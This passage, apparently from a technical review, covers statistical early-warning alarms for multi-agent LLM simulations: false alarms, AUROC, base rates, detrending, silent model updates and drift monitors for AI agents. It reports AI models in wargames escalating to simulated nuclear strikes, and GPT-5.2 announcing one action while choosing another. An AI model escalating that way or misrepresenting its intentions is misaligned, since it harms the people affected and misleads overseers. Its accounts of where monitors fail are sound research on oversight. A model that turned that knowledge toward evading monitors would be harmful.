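Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the action was below 200, but exceeded them in 70% of actions between 200 and 500 and in 60% of those above 500. These figures don't show that a gap between signal and action gives early warning, because the gap and the severe action occur in the same round. Severe actions are also more likely to exceed their signals because more of the scale lies below them. A useful test would be whether a gap in one round predicts a severe action in the next.

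In the Regime Survival game, an alarm for actions that exceeded their signals would not have gone off. In round 18, GPT-5.2 announced 350 but chose 80. An alarm for gaps in either direction would have gone off then, one round before the strike, but such gaps are common. If GPT-5.2 independently fell short of its signal in 15% of rounds, an alarm for shortfalls would go off at least once in about 94% of 18-round runs.

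The announcements themselves gave a better warning. They rose from 175 to 350 while the actions fell, and a line through those two values reaches 525 in round 19, above the threshold for nuclear use. This is one game chosen in hindsight, so it only justifies testing the slope of announcements on other games. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 explicit conditional threats that Payne analysed and often did not carry them out, so false alarms are likely.

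A safeguard can also work without a forecast. The software receives each choice before carrying it out, so it could pause whenever an agent chose an action at or above 450. The lead time would be zero rounds, but in a simulation that is enough to stop the strike.

### When the same situation leads to different choices

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) provides evidence on the limits of forecasting. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios written by experts. Variations in the country and wording produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses in total.

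In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. All five of a model's answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. That share ranged from 13% for Gemini to 42% for DeepSeek. The order of the options changed each time, which may explain some of the disagreement, although the models only modestly preferred particular positions.

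The benchmark consists of single questions, so it has no time series and can't test a trend. Its results still matter for early warning. If a model can answer the same prompt with either a threat of nuclear force or a peaceful response, two runs with identical histories can diverge in the next round, as did the two API-credit teams whose records matched up to round three.

A small constant risk can also produce a strike without any trend. Most nuclear answers in the benchmark were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9% of the time. If an agent had that chance of using nuclear weapons in every round, 24% of 14-round runs would include at least one strike.

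Some of the risk is visible before the first round. The average share of nuclear options was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike increased the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4.2 for GPT-5.2. The effect on GPT-5.2 is small compared with the change Payne saw under deadlines, but repeating the wording in every round could have a larger effect.

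*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same nine scripted rounds of escalation and has them choose only the tenth move. Only the language varies. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. The slope of escalation over the first nine rounds is the same in every case, so it cannot explain the difference.

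Running copies of a simulation from just before a critical round, as in the disturbance test, would measure this uncertainty directly. If 20 of 100 copies end in a nuclear strike, the estimated risk is 20%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Extending the deadline in another 100 copies would show how much of the risk comes from the deadline. Neither Rivera and colleagues nor Payne tried this method, but it would have suited the Regime Survival game, where the past actions made a ceasefire seem likely.

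## False alarms and missed events

The slope of GPT-5.2's announcements gave a warning in one game, chosen in hindsight. To test how well such an alarm works, a researcher has to fix the rule in advance and apply it to many runs, including harmless ones.

### Scoring an alarm

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs in which the alarm sounds, and the detection rate is the same share for harmful runs. Precision is the share of alarms that come from harmful runs. Suppose 2% of 1,000 runs end in collapse, and an alarm has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

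| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that collapse | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Runs that do not | 98 | 882 | 980 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms are right, a precision of about 16%. If half of the runs collapsed, the same alarm would have a precision of 90%. Precision measured where disasters are common, as in Payne's games, is therefore a poor estimate of precision where they are rare.

Overall accuracy is even more misleading. This alarm is correct for 900 of the 1,000 runs, but one that never sounds would be correct for 980. The alarm is still informative, because only 0.2% of the runs in which it doesn't sound collapse, about a ninth of the base rate.

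An alarm should count as a detection only if it leaves enough time to respond. If the response takes three rounds, an alarm two rounds before the collapse should count as a miss. Average lead time should also be reported with the detection rate, because the average leaves out runs that had no alarm.

Moving an alarm's threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose an indicator follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both kinds of run, but averages 2.56 standard deviations higher in runs that collapse. With the same 2% base rate, five thresholds give these results:

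| False alarm rate | Detection rate | True alarms per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 19.6 | 294 | 6% |
| 10% | 90% | 18.0 | 98 | 16% |
| 5% | 82% | 16.4 | 49 | 25% |
| 1% | 59% | 11.9 | 9.8 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 6.0 | 1.0 | 86% |

Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect indicator gives 1. The indicator in the table has an AUROC of 0.97, but at 90% detection, five out of six of its alarms are false. The AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing indicators but can't show whether anyone should act on their alarms.

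Measuring a low false alarm rate takes many harmless runs. If an alarm doesn't go off in any of ten harmless runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26% (with 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such runs without a false alarm. Many of the agent experiments described so far had five or ten runs per setting.

### Twenty indicators at once

Researchers can easily compute dozens of statistics from a simulation log. If they test 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Trying one indicator with every combination of five window lengths and four smoothing bandwidths also makes 20 tests, although their results will be correlated.

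The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% false alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 indicators, each gets a rate of 0.25%, and the combined rate stays just under 5%. However, the correction makes each indicator miss more harmful runs. An indicator that averages 2.5 standard deviations higher in harmful runs would detect 80% of those runs at a 5% false alarm rate, but only 38% at 0.25%.

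Bonferroni's correction is too strict when indicators move together, as variance and autocorrelation often do. A researcher with plenty of harmless replicates can set a better threshold by putting all the indicators on a common scale, such as percentiles, and recording the highest reading across all indicators and rounds in each replicate. A threshold that only 5% of these maxima exceed accounts for the number of indicators, their correlation and the repeated checking.

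### How many collapses variance catches

Much of the initial research on early-warning signals examined systems already known to be approaching a tipping point, so it could not measure false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, estimated the rates of both false alarms and missed events for three records: 40 readings from a simulated population under growing pressure, 16 from water fleas that experimenters pushed towards a crash, and 121 from an Antarctic ice core before a glaciation.

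Boettiger and Hastings fitted two models to each record, one stable and one approaching a fold, and generated 500 artificial series from each. They then used two methods to try to tell the two kinds of series apart. The first was Kendall's tau for the variance in a rolling window half as long as the series. The second was a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the fold model fits a series than the stable model does.

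| Record | Collapses caught by variance at 5% false alarms | Collapses caught by likelihood ratio at 5% false alarms | False alarms from variance at 90% detection | False alarms from likelihood ratio at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, variance did about as well as a random alarm. At a base rate of 2%, even the 25% for the simulated population would mean five true alarms for every 49 false ones.

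The test conditions favored variance because the artificial series satisfied the theory's assumptions. Real runs add more ways to miss a collapse, such as stable components that mask the signal and sudden jumps with no build-up. The conditions favored the likelihood ratio even more, because it compared the same models that had produced the data. Nobody has an equally reliable equation for a group of language-model agents, although the growth rule in a fishery simulation comes close to one for the fish stock.

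### The prosecutor's fallacy

In *People v. Collins*, an expert witness put the chance that a random person would match the victim's description at less than 1 in 12 million, and the lower courts took this as proof of guilt. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. A city of millions might contain several people who match, so even when an innocent person is very unlikely to match, the chance that a matching person is innocent may not be small.

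*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that researchers commit a version of this fallacy when they test a warning signal only on systems that collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. Conditions never worsened, so there was no tipping point approaching, but the population still died out by chance in 266 runs. (The paper gives the total number of runs as both 20,000 and 1,000.) Before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than they did across all the runs.

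The rise comes from selecting only the populations that collapsed. A population near its steady state tends to return to it, so it can reach the critical size only through a rapid series of losses. These losses raise the autocorrelation, and they also raise the variance because they take the population unusually far from its average. Researchers who studied only the 266 collapses would have reported a successful warning signal.

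Drake replied in 2013 that this pattern might be useful for forecasting chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2013) disagreed in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*. They simulated a system with only one steady state, which cannot tip, and selected the runs that strayed at least 3.6 standard deviations from it. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before these excursions too. The pattern is a sign of any large excursion, and such excursions happen so quickly that it would leave little time to respond. Researchers can test Drake's view in a simulation by counting how often the pattern precedes a collapse and how often it fades without one.

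Measuring the false alarm rate requires scoring every run, including the harmless ones. If a researcher keeps only the logs of 20 collapsed fisheries and finds rising variance in 18, the detection rate is 90%, but the false alarm rate is unknown. The same alarm rule also has to run from the first round of every log, because a harmless run has no collapse to mark where the analysis should stop.

Some studies test a predictor on the first quarter of each run, which relies on hindsight because nobody knows during a run how long it will last. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, rebuilt a published predictor of agent failures and found an AUROC of 0.63 at the one-quarter mark, but 0.57 at a fixed step that gave it a similar amount to read. The final length of the run alone had an AUROC of 0.61. In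 GovSim, the length of the first quarter would fully reveal whether a run survived, because it is exactly three rounds in a surviving run and always less in a collapsed one.

### Beehives and lakes

In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested the signals on ten honey bee colonies in northern Italy. Mites infested five of the colonies, and four of those collapsed. The researchers treated the other five, which all survived. Sensors inside the hives recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November 2018.

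| Indicator | AUROC, daily averages | AUROC, 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but similar trends in healthy hives made them poor predictors. With so few hives, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.19, so none differs clearly from 0.5. A useful signal may still exist, but beekeepers have no reason to rely on one based on this experiment.

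Proverbio and colleagues also built an alarm from the best indicator, falling mean temperature, and chose its thresholds using the same ten hives. With 20-minute readings, the alarm eventually sounded in all ten. With daily averages, it sounded in all five treated hives but only three of the five infested ones. The researchers argue that an imperfect alert a month early could still help a beekeeper who can take preventive action. Whether it would help depends on the consequences of taking that action in a healthy hive.

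*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested the signals on plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 series that led up to an abrupt change and 242 that did not. Most indicators did no better than chance. Indicators that combined several series did slightly better, and a neural network trained to recognise tipping points did poorly. The study used the smoothing and seasonal corrections that worked best on the changing lakes, so its results are closer to a best case than to what a live test would show.

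Defenders of early-warning signals can reply that many of these lakes were never approaching a tipping point. O'Brien and colleagues' analysis supports this, because only 4 of the 18 plankton totals they classified (two per lake) showed the features of a tipping point. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) describes shallow lakes as the ecosystems where the theory should work best. It cites an experiment in which variance and autocorrelation rose before a Wisconsin lake's food web changed, as Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish. It also cites sediment from a lake that flickered between clear and turbid water years before it turned permanently turbid.

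The Wisconsin experiment is stronger evidence than the sediment record because the researchers caused the change themselves. The sediment record comes from a lake already known to have collapsed, so it is open to the prosecutor's fallacy. The experiment shows that the signal can appear, but not how often an alarm would be wrong.

If the signals work only in the right kind of system, a researcher has to identify the system first, and a mistake can lead to a false alarm or a missed event. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals but never tip. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* reports a missed event. Most indicators fell before the second wave in European countries, and simulations suggested that the epidemic had not settled after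 the first.

### Learned predictors that read unfinished runs

Instead of choosing a statistic, a researcher can train a model on finished runs and apply it to new ones as they unfold. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to process a team's transcript after every step and output either "continue" or "alarm". An alarm also includes the step that went wrong and the agent responsible. The teams worked on mathematics, coding and research questions, so the event being predicted is a failed task.

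On held-out runs, AgentForesight raised a false alarm in 2.4% of successful runs and found the exact step of the decisive error in 59.5% of failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general model, found the exact step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised false alarms in 43.2% of successful ones.

About half of the runs in this collection failed. If only 2% did, and AgentForesight raised an alarm in every one of them, 1,000 runs would produce 20 true alarms and about 24 false ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would raise more than 420 false alarms. AgentForesight's 2.4% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from about four of 170 successful test runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 6%. More than half of the failures also came from errors that the researchers inserted into successful runs. Such sudden mistakes may be easier to notice than a fishing community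 taking slightly too much every month.

In *Dream2Discern*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the same collection to predict each run's final outcome. During training, they repeatedly made small changes to the model's weights that made the recorded runs harder to classify, then trained it to classify them correctly despite the changes. The best version had an AUROC of 0.958, but at the threshold that caught 95% of failures, it also flagged 32% of successful runs. If 2% of runs failed, 1,000 runs would produce 19 true alarms and about 313 false ones.

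In the same paper's tests, AgentForesight flagged 90% of successful runs when set to 95% detection. Its false alarm rate is low at its usual setting, but both rates are points on the same trade-off between detection and false alarms, so a comparison between predictors should show the whole curve.

The Dream2Discern paper handles repeated checking and lead time well. For its final decisions, it sets the threshold using the highest level each successful training run reached at any step, similar to the correction for 20 indicators. When it compares accuracy with speed, it counts a missed failure as detected at the end of the run, so missing difficult cases doesn't make a predictor appear faster. In one coding run, Dream2Discern predicted failure two steps before the software reported a failed test.

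### Beating what is known before the run

A predictor can have a high AUROC without using any information from the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A rule that assigns a risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first task and 0.9 to every attempt at the second has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5 because it assigns every attempt the same risk.

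A task's difficulty can often be estimated in advance. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Ge and colleagues, who predicted success on a standard set of software repairs with an AUROC of 0.841 using only properties of the task. Using the problem description alone gave 0.786. Published values for predictors based on the agent's behaviour during the task are often between 0.85 and 0.94, so much of their apparent performance could come from identifying difficult tasks.

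To separate the two sources of skill, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task. In a collection of 80,036 coding runs, a predictor given five steps had an AUROC of 0.69 across all runs but only 0.54 within tasks. With 20 steps, the AUROC was 0.75 across all runs and 0.65 within tasks. Failures were easier to predict later in a run and when the agent's model was weaker. In another collection, from a stronger model, the released version of Dubey's detector scored between 0.44 and 0.55 over the first 30 steps, even when comparing runs of different tasks.

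One early result within tasks looked significant on its own (p = 0.027) but was not significant after Holm's correction for multiple tests. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, so 0.027 would fail even with only two tests.

In an agent simulation, the settings alone can predict the outcome. In Kulshreshtha and colleagues' fishery, one uncooperative agent cut the survival rate of GPT-5-mini groups from 100% to 20%. With equal numbers of runs from the two conditions, knowing whether there is an uncooperative agent predicts which groups survive with an AUROC of 0.92 before the run starts. If rising variance scored 0.90 on the same runs, it might only be detecting the uncooperative agent indirectly.

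An indicator therefore has to pass two tests. Adding it should improve a forecast based only on the settings, and it should distinguish runs that end well from runs that end badly when their settings are identical. The second test requires settings that produce both outcomes, so a researcher may first have to search for conditions under which perhaps a third to two-thirds of runs collapse.

Task difficulty can't explain all of the predictive skill of AgentForesight and Dream2Discern, because many of the failed runs in their collection are altered copies of successful runs. A predictor might still learn to recognise signs of the alteration instead of signs of failure.

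### How costs set the threshold

A false alarm rate of 5% is a convention from hypothesis testing. As Boettiger and Hastings point out, hypothesis testing assumes that a false alarm is worse than a missed event, which is a strange assumption for catastrophes. A better threshold would be based on how much harm each error would cause.

Let p be the probability, given everything recorded so far, that a run will end badly. Stopping a harmless run costs F, and missing a harmful one costs M more than stopping it would have done. The expected cost of stopping is (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of continuing is pM. Stopping is cheaper when

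p > F/(F + M)

If a missed collapse costs nine times as much as an unnecessary stop, the researcher should stop any run with more than a 10% chance of collapse. For the normally distributed indicator described earlier, with its 2% base rate, the best thresholds are:

| Cost of a missed collapse, relative to an unnecessary stop | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 0.3% | 41% | 76% |
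| 10 times | 2.9% | 75% | 35% |
| 49 times | 10% | 90% | 16% |
| 1,000 times | 46% | 99% | 4% |

The alarm with 16% precision is therefore the right one to use if a missed collapse is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. If the two errors were equally bad, this alarm would be worse than no alarm, because it would cause 98 unnecessary stops to prevent 18 collapses.

The seriousness of a missed event relative to a false alarm depends on the purpose of the simulation. A simulated nuclear strike hurts nobody, so if the aim is to save computing time, the loss from a missed event, M, may be no more than the computing time for the remaining rounds. If the researcher is testing an alarm for later use in a real market or power grid, M should reflect the loss that a missed event would cause there.

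Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied a setting where false alarms and missed events mainly waste computing time. They replayed recorded coding runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many tasks the agents solved. In the main test, stopping unpromising runs after five steps helped only if the predictor's AUROC within tasks was at least 0.84 with a larger budget, or 0.93 with a smaller one. Early predictors reached 0.50 to 0.55. Using the budget on easier tasks first worked much better. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Vasudev and colleagues in which a predictor that did well on recorded runs made live agents less successful, because its interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

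A weak alarm is more useful if the researcher responds by pausing the run rather than stopping it. The researcher could then apply a second test, such as disturbing copies of the run and timing their recovery. Suppose the second test also detects 90% of events and gives false alarms in 10% of runs without one, and its errors are independent of the first test's. Of the 18 true and 98 false alarms per 1,000 runs, about 16 true and 10 false ones would remain. Precision would rise from 16% to 62%, but overall detection would fall from 90% to 81%. The errors are more likely to be independent if the second test collects new evidence, because a fluctuation that causes a false alarm in one statistic would often cause one in another computed from the same series.

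## When conditions change during a run

A threshold set on harmless runs keeps its false alarm rate only if later runs resemble them. Rolling-window statistics also depend on the assumption that conditions hardly change within each window. Boettiger and Hastings point out that this assumption conflicts with the reason for using early-warning signals, which is that the system may be changing. Nonstationarity, meaning any change over time in the statistical properties of a series, occurs near a tipping point, but in agent simulations it also has many ordinary causes.

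### Ordinary causes of a rising statistic

The first rounds of a run partly reflect its designer's setup. In the agent-based model of *A Simulation of Ageing and Care Accessibility in Italian Inner Areas* (2025), outputs such as the burden on caregivers seemed to settle between rounds 20 and 40, and a formal test for start-up bias gave a minimum warm-up of 30 rounds. Researchers usually discard the warm-up, but discarding 30 rounds would leave no data from a 12-round fishery simulation. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) instead has every agent write one post before the first round so that the feed doesn't start empty, and excludes a run if fewer than half of any model family's agents succeed. The agents' behaviour can still change afterwards.

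Memory may be one reason agents' behaviour changes during a run. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) attributes nonstationary behaviour to growing text histories, selective retrieval and repeated summarising. It hypothesises that agents start to lose their assigned character once the conversation outgrows the text they can hold uncompressed. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored irrelevant preferences, such as a dislike of spending, in the memories of eight models. The models then chose worse settings for their software tools at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The study compared fixed memories, not successive rounds, but an agent that saved such a preference in round 20 could behave differently from then on. The drift that Dongre and colleagues measured levelled off, so some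 memory effects may be little more than a long start-up period.

The membership of a group can also change. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) starts with eight agents and runs for up to 80 rounds, but no agent lives beyond age 20, so all the founders are gone after the first quarter of a full-length run. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents die when their energy reaches zero and can spend 150 units of it to reproduce. The emergency simulation in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) removes agents who evacuate, then clears everyone's history and reactivates them before the next part of the script. A window that spans that reset mixes data from agents with different memories. Agents can also learn even when the membership is fixed, and this learning set off repeated alarms when Helm and colleagues set fixed limits from an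 early period.

Scheduled events have a more predictable effect. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So et al., 2026) simulates a 100-round market in which the asset's true value jumps from 100 to 120 in round 33 and falls to 90 in round 66. If the price followed the value exactly, a 20-round window ending in round 42 would contain ten prices of 100 and ten of 120, giving a variance of 100 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.85. Both signals would look like a warning, although the price had moved only once. The variance would return to zero by round 52.

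Repeated events, such as a daily reset of API credits, can also distort both statistics. For seasonal diseases, *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* advises collecting data over several years to tell a lasting trend from a seasonal wave.

### When the model behind the agents changes

A company that hosts a language model can update it at any time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They compared the probabilities that each model assigned to its first output token and found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the models. For several providers, the rate was around one change per model per year.

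At that rate, an update has only a 0.3% chance of occurring during a one-day run, but there is a 39% chance that reference runs from six months earlier came from a different version. Old baselines are therefore a bigger problem than updates during a run. Hourly testing costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the hosted models that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through one large gateway returned the probabilities the test needs.

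A model can change while its name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that the name "deepseek-chat" has stayed in use since May 2024 while the model behind it has moved through several versions. All nine providers examined in the paper offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which dated version each general name currently points to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the published safety evaluation. Using a dated version reduces the risk of an unnoticed change, and repeating a few reference runs alongside each new experiment would help detect any changes that still occur.

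### Why a shrinking group looks less stable

Deaths can raise the variance of a group's average behaviour by arithmetic alone. Suppose each of N agents has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The sum of their actions has variance Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ², because each agent contributes its own variance and each pair adds a shared part. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the mean:

Var(mean) = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

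The first part does not depend on the number of agents, while the second shrinks as the group grows. A community like CIVA can support about 25 residents, so the table shows what happens if 15 of 25 die and the other 10 behave exactly as before.

| Correlation between agents, ρ | Variance with 25 agents (σ² = 1) | Variance with 10 agents | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 150% |
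| 0.1 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.550 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.7% |

If the agents act independently, the variance rises 2.5-fold, which could easily trigger a false alarm about a loss of stability. With a correlation of 0.5, the increase would be too small to notice in most runs.

Ross and colleagues used the same formula to study correlated errors among market agents. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.48. Pairs of more capable models tended to be more correlated, while sharing a provider made no clear difference.

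If agents in a community were equally correlated, losing 15 of 25 would raise the variance by only about 6%. The correlation would still need measuring in each simulation, because Ross and colleagues compared different models' answers to separate scenarios, not agents' behaviour from round to round.

The correlation can also change during a run. If it rose from 0.1 to 0.5 in a group of 25, the variance would almost quadruple without any deaths and without any agent becoming more erratic. A shared news feed could cause such a rise. In one condition of the market experiment, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average gap between price and true value reached five to seven times its baseline. The danger to the market was real, even though no tipping point is needed to explain the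 wider gap.

Autocorrelation helps identify a shrinking group. If all the agents' fluctuations, including the part they share, fade at the same rate, the group mean has the same autocorrelation whether there are 25 agents or 10. Logging the number of active agents and the average variance of individual agents would make the cause even clearer.

### Removing too little of a trend, or too much

Trends cause a different problem because they can raise both variance and autocorrelation. For example, if fluctuations are independent from round to round and have a variance of 1, a leftover slope of 0.1 per round in a 20-round window adds 0.33 to the variance and produces an autocorrelation of roughly 0.2. If the slope steepens to 0.2 per round, the added variance rises to 1.33 and the autocorrelation to roughly 0.5. This looks like critical slowing down, even though the fluctuations have not changed.

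Smoothing too closely has the opposite effect. Suppose the recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.1, so the variance of the fluctuations rises from 0.5 to 5 and their autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. If a researcher first subtracts a five-round moving average from the series, the variance rises only from 0.28 to 0.40, and the autocorrelation rises from −0.14 to about zero. The moving average follows slow fluctuations closely, so subtracting it removes most of the evidence of slow recovery.

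*The problem of detrending when analysing potential indicators of disease elimination* (Gama Dessavre, Southall and colleagues, 2019) reports both kinds of error in a simulated epidemic that was dying out. The variance between replicates rose as the theory predicted, but smoothing each run separately with a 50-point window made the variance within that run fall. A smoother trend line produced false spikes.

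Subtracting the average of just four replicates brought the results close to the theory. However, the distorted variance was less noisy, so it was better at distinguishing runs in which the disease died out from runs in which it did not. Someone who only needs a working alarm should therefore compare smoothing methods on reference runs rather than choose by theory alone.

The method of removing the trend can even reverse the conclusion. *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* analyses whooping cough records from Mississippi. Removing the trend using data from other places made every indicator rise, which might suggest that the disease was disappearing. With Gaussian smoothing, the coefficient of variation was flat or falling slightly, which would suggest that the disease was emerging. The paper draws no conclusion about Mississippi from these results.

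A moving average of past rounds is the simplest option for a live alarm, and *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025) uses one because it would be easy to use in a surveillance system. The average lags behind the latest measurement by a constant amount during a steady decline. When the decline accelerates, as in an overfished lake, the lag grows, so part of the trend remains after the average is subtracted.

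### Telling slow recovery from stronger noise

After removing the trend, a researcher can estimate the recovery rate λ and the noise size σ separately. Here σ is again the size of the random pushes on the system, not the spread of one agent's behaviour. With one measurement per round, λ is minus the natural logarithm of the lag-1 autocorrelation. Since the variance V is σ²/(2λ), σ² = 2λV.

| What changed | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Estimated λ | Estimated σ² |
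|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recovery slowed | 2 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Noise grew | 2 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 25 independent agents fell to 10 | 2.5 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Recovery slowed and noise shrank | 1 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Variance alone cannot distinguish the second row from the third, which is partly why Dakos and colleagues recommend combining several indicators. The last row shows a missed event, in which a community becomes less stable but its variance stays the same because the random disturbances shrink.

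The calculation fails if the noise itself becomes more persistent. Morr and Boers (2023), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, studied random pushes that fade at a rate θ. The variance of the system is then

V = κ²/(2λθ(λ + θ))

where κ is the strength of the pushes. Swapping λ and θ leaves this formula unchanged, and the same is true of the autocorrelation. For example, suppose one system has a constant λ of 0.5 while θ falls from 2 to 0.5, and another has a constant θ of 0.5 while λ falls from 2 to 0.5. In both, the variance rises tenfold and the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.76 to 0.91, but only the second system is losing stability.

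Morr and Boers estimate how fast the system recovers and how fast the noise fades by fitting the autocorrelations at lags of one, two and three rounds. They have to assume which is faster, and they assume it is the noise. This assumption is often reasonable for the climate but less certain for language-model agents, which may keep quoting an odd message for many rounds.

### Comparing each round with harmless runs

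The ideal trend line is the average of many replicates, which researchers can get from a simulation but not from a real epidemic or lake. The researcher runs harmless replicates with the same settings. From the live run's measurement in each round, the researcher then subtracts the replicates' average for that round and divides the result by their standard deviation for that round. Start-up effects, scheduled shocks and the agents' growing memories largely cancel out if they affect every run in the same way.

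Four replicates may be enough to remove the trend. Subtracting their average increases the variance by a quarter in every round, so it creates no trend of its own. Estimating the standard deviation takes more runs. The estimated variance in any one round has a standard error of about 32% with 20 replicates and 10% with 200.

Deaths don't cancel out as well because they happen at different times in different runs. If half of the reference runs have 25 agents in round 40 and the others have 10, their average describes neither group. Comparing the live run with replicates that had a similar number of agents at that point would be fairer, but it would leave fewer replicates for each comparison.

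The alarm threshold can come from the same runs. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) treats a whole run as one observation, so it need not assume that the rounds within a run are independent. The runs must still be exchangeable, meaning that the new run is statistically no different from the reference runs. Under that condition, if the threshold were the highest reading from 19 harmless runs, a new harmless run would have at most a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm.

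When conditions have changed, Opoku and Banahene give more weight to the reference runs that most resemble the current one. They also calculate how many equally weighted runs the collection is equivalent to, by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. If ten of 100 runs have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0.05, the collection is equivalent to about 21 runs, so a threshold based on it is much less certain than one based on 100 equally weighted runs.

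### A reference of the wrong size

A threshold can be wrong even when its reference data come from the right conditions. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) simulated a drift monitor for 17 agents at a financial institution. The monitor represents each piece of an agent's written reasoning as a list of numbers, averages the latest 100 lists, and measures how far that average is from an approved baseline. The simulation used synthetic data and no language model.

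A common way to set the threshold is to split the baseline in half repeatedly and measure how far apart the halves are. For the lowest-risk agents, the baseline had only 50 examples, so each half had 25. Averages of small groups are noisier, which raised the threshold to 0.126. Resampling groups of 50 and 100, the sizes used in the real comparison, gave a threshold of about 0.052. Under the higher threshold, one agent that had drifted enough to require taking it out of service was only flagged for human review.

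The same mistake caused false alarms among the highest-risk agents, whose baseline had 500 examples. The threshold was set by splitting the baseline into two groups of 250, which varied less than the 100 recent examples in the real comparison. This made the threshold too low, so the monitor flagged about 90% of unchanged agents instead of the intended 5%. With groups of the right sizes, it flagged all seven altered agents and none of the ten others.

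This demonstrates the error clearly but is an easy test of the monitor, because the drift was large and the examples were independent. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that autocorrelation in real data could make their thresholds allow too many false alarms. In an agent simulation, the matching would have to cover at least the window length, the number of agents and the number of measurements per round.

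### Surrogate series and window lengths

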